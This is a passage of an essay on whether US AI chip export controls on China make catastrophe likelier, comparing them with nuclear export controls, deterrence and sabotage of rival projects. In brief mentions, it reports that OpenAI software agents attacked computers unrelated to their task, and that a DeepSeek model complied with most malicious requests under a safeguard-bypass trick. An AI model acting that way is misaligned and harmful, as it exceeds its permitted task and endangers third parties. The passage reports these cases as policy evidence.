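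In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei explained how a lead could make people safer. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, its companies might spend six months of that time making their systems safe. If the United States and China were level, neither could risk waiting. He admitted that the plan might be futile. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would profit from the policy it recommends, though that does not make the argument wrong.

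The actual lead has averaged about seven months, but a six-month pause would probably use up less than six months of it, because Chinese companies make some of their progress by learning from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without that learning. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, their Chinese rivals would also wait six months longer to imitate it. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that American companies could be somewhat more cautious without first widening their lead.

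The Iranian case both supports and weakens the claim that extra time makes people safer. Controls on materials slowed Iran's nuclear programme until diplomats reached the 2015 agreement, but nobody used the time gained by the bombing of June 2025 to reach a settlement.

Another argument for the controls is that they leave fewer organisations with the most powerful systems. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards.

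The Condor missile supports this argument, because export controls helped to end the project before three countries had the weapon. Pakistan counts against it, because the network that Khan built to evade the controls later supplied other countries. Restricting AI to fewer companies also helps only if those companies are careful, and American laboratories have had serious failures. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's software agents attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, as *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express recounts.

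The United States could also offer chips in return for promises about safety. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Nuclear suppliers made a similar offer when they sold reactors to countries that accepted inspections. Taiwan's retreat in 1976 shows that pressure from a supplier can work. The American withdrawal from the Iran agreement in 2018 shows how a supplier can ruin the bargain and make its later promises less credible.

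In 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, reportedly in return for Chinese minerals, and then asked for a share of the revenue. Neither government has announced any safety commitment as part of these deals. Lind and Mastanduno object that controls meant to limit an adversary's military power lose their purpose when officials bargain with them. A trade for safety promises would have the same problem unless the promises reduced the danger more than the chips increased it.

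### The case that they make it more likely

A country that is ahead may use its lead to go faster. In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed such calls as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. American companies were ahead at the time, but he evidently did not feel able to wait. The United States similarly used its Cold War lead in electronics to build cruise missiles and guided bombs.

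Countries that lead in a technology sometimes hold back. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the 1963 test ban while France and China were still catching up. The treaty was easier to accept because they could keep testing underground and could detect atmospheric tests from far away.

The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. In the September essay, Amodei proposed an agreement with China on the pace of AI development. He also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and to stop unauthorised renting abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026).

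It is hard to know whether Beijing would have been more receptive to talks on AI safety without the chip controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that American officials had tried to discuss the subject and, as he understood it, had found little interest in China. But the United States had already been restricting chips for more than two years, so his account doesn't show how China would have responded without them. The Soviet refusal to give China a model bomb is a warning that denial can give a country grounds to attack later agreements, because China used that refusal to attack the test ban. But the Soviet Union signed arms agreements in 1972 and 1987 while CoCom's embargo was in force, so denial did not prevent agreement when both sides wanted one for other reasons.

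The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the follower uses the pause to catch up. According to the article, the follower stops doing this when it comes to fear an AI catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of AI accidents with Beijing could be more useful than another round of controls. But a model of this kind can't show how large either effect would be, and a follower with very few chips could not catch up during a short pause.

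Another worry is that the controls will push China to build its own supply of chips, after which the United States would have nothing left to withhold. The Soviet Union lost its influence over China's nuclear programme this way in 1960. India, however, took about twenty years to develop its own cryogenic engine, and China's chip effort looks more like India's so far. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

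The most serious danger concerns Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. A China that cannot buy those chips has more reason to seize the factories and less to lose if a war destroys them. Chinese leaders might want the factories destroyed if they feared that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming lead Amodei wants, a question few defenders of the controls have answered in detail.

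Japan's war for oil supports the worry that chip controls could push China to attack Taiwan, but the Soviet Union lived under CoCom for decades without going to war over it. TSMC's factories would also be much less useful to a captor than oil wells. The fear that China might want to destroy them is harder to dismiss, since that would require no technical skill. But China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, and a war would wreck much of its other trade. Beijing's claim to the island is also decades older than TSMC, so the chip controls are probably a minor influence on whether it attacks.

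### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that every chip it cannot sell in China is a potential sale for Huawei. If Chinese companies kept buying American chips, Huawei would have less money to improve its own, and the United States could later threaten to cut off the supply.

The Soviet case best supports this view, because Soviet computer and chemical industries came to rely on Western designs and equipment. The Japanese case calls for caution, because Japan's dependence on American oil did not restrain it in China and made the eventual cutoff more dangerous.

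Amodei accepts part of Nvidia's argument. He told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest, so a rival chip industry in 2040 is almost irrelevant to him. Chips sold today would train models now, and a company that owns enough of them "can make model after model". His reply is strong if his timetable is right, but if it is off by a decade, the United States will have helped Huawei find customers and gained much less in return.

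For now, China's government may have made it impossible for the United States to keep the country dependent on American chips. In August 2025 it asked publicly owned computing centres to buy more than half of their chips from domestic producers, according to Brussels Report, and it has since kept most H200s out. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains this as an effort to develop the country's own industry. Chinese companies want the American chips more than their government does, however, so Beijing could change its mind if the shortage gets worse.

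Renting out chips gives a supplier more control than selling them. A cloud company can end a customer's access at once, as Amodei pointed out in the same interview, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. He was therefore less worried about Chinese companies renting from American providers, but he thought the practice would eventually have to stop, at least on a large scale. The November 2026 rule now restricts that kind of access, while the H200 can still be sold case by case. This is an odd combination for a government that wants leverage, because it cannot take back a chip once China has it.

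### Threatening a rival's AI projects

Some writers would go beyond withholding chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In their account, major powers would expect rivals to disable any project that seemed likely to give one country overwhelming power, so nobody would risk starting one. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

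*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran among the precedents for such a system, and says the system would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. Iran is a discouraging precedent for both conditions. It responded to the sabotage of 2021 by enriching uranium to a higher level, and inspectors lost track of its uranium stockpile after the bombing of 2025.

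Defenders could reply that deterrence works through threats, and that attacks show it has failed. Iran's case partly supports this, since Iran apparently never built a bomb and fear of attack may have been one of the reasons. But that fear did not stop Iran from building thousands of centrifuges and getting close to a bomb. Iran also could not threaten the American nuclear programme in return. China could threaten American data centres, which might make both countries more cautious but would make any attack far more dangerous. The United States decided against bombing China even in 1964, before China had any nuclear weapons.

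*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that secret sabotage may become increasingly difficult as AI improves monitoring, and that companies may learn to protect their systems against cyberattack. Governments would then have only the threat of missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Something similar happened with Iran's mountain plant at Fordow, which the United States eventually bombed.

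False alarms are also likely. Iran's centrifuges broke so often on their own that outsiders still disagree about how much damage Stuxnet did. AI projects have unexplained failures too, and in a crisis a government might mistake one for an attack.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI chips go out of date within a few years, whereas a simple atomic bomb would still be devastating. A company that gets one large shipment of chips and no more will soon fall behind. A continuing embargo is therefore more powerful for chips than it was for nuclear weapons, provided the target cannot make good replacements.

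Customers can rent AI computing power remotely, which was not possible with a nuclear weapons plant. The closest precedents are Iran's share in the Eurodif enrichment consortium and India's closely guarded Cray supercomputer. Remote access to computing power is much easier to arrange than either of those, and far more companies can offer it. Export officials, who used to ask where a machine was and who had it, now also have to find out who is using it from another country.

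Models are easy to copy as well. A spy who stole an AI model would have the finished product, whereas one who stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, which took China years to produce. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls* includes the objection to Amodei's essay that China could steal the first very powerful models almost immediately. It also gives a partial answer, that the thief might lack enough chips to run many copies. Chip controls could therefore limit how widely China used a stolen model, but they could not prevent the theft, and they would be of little use if a few copies were enough to cause a disaster.

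Finally, nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium, measure its enrichment and estimate how many weeks remained before there was enough for a bomb. AI has no equivalent measurement. Amodei has suggested the arms talks of the 1970s as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself, but The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Officials can enforce the American limit on rented computing power, but it does not mark the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Without knowing that point, nobody can say whether delaying China by seven months would prevent a catastrophe or make no difference.
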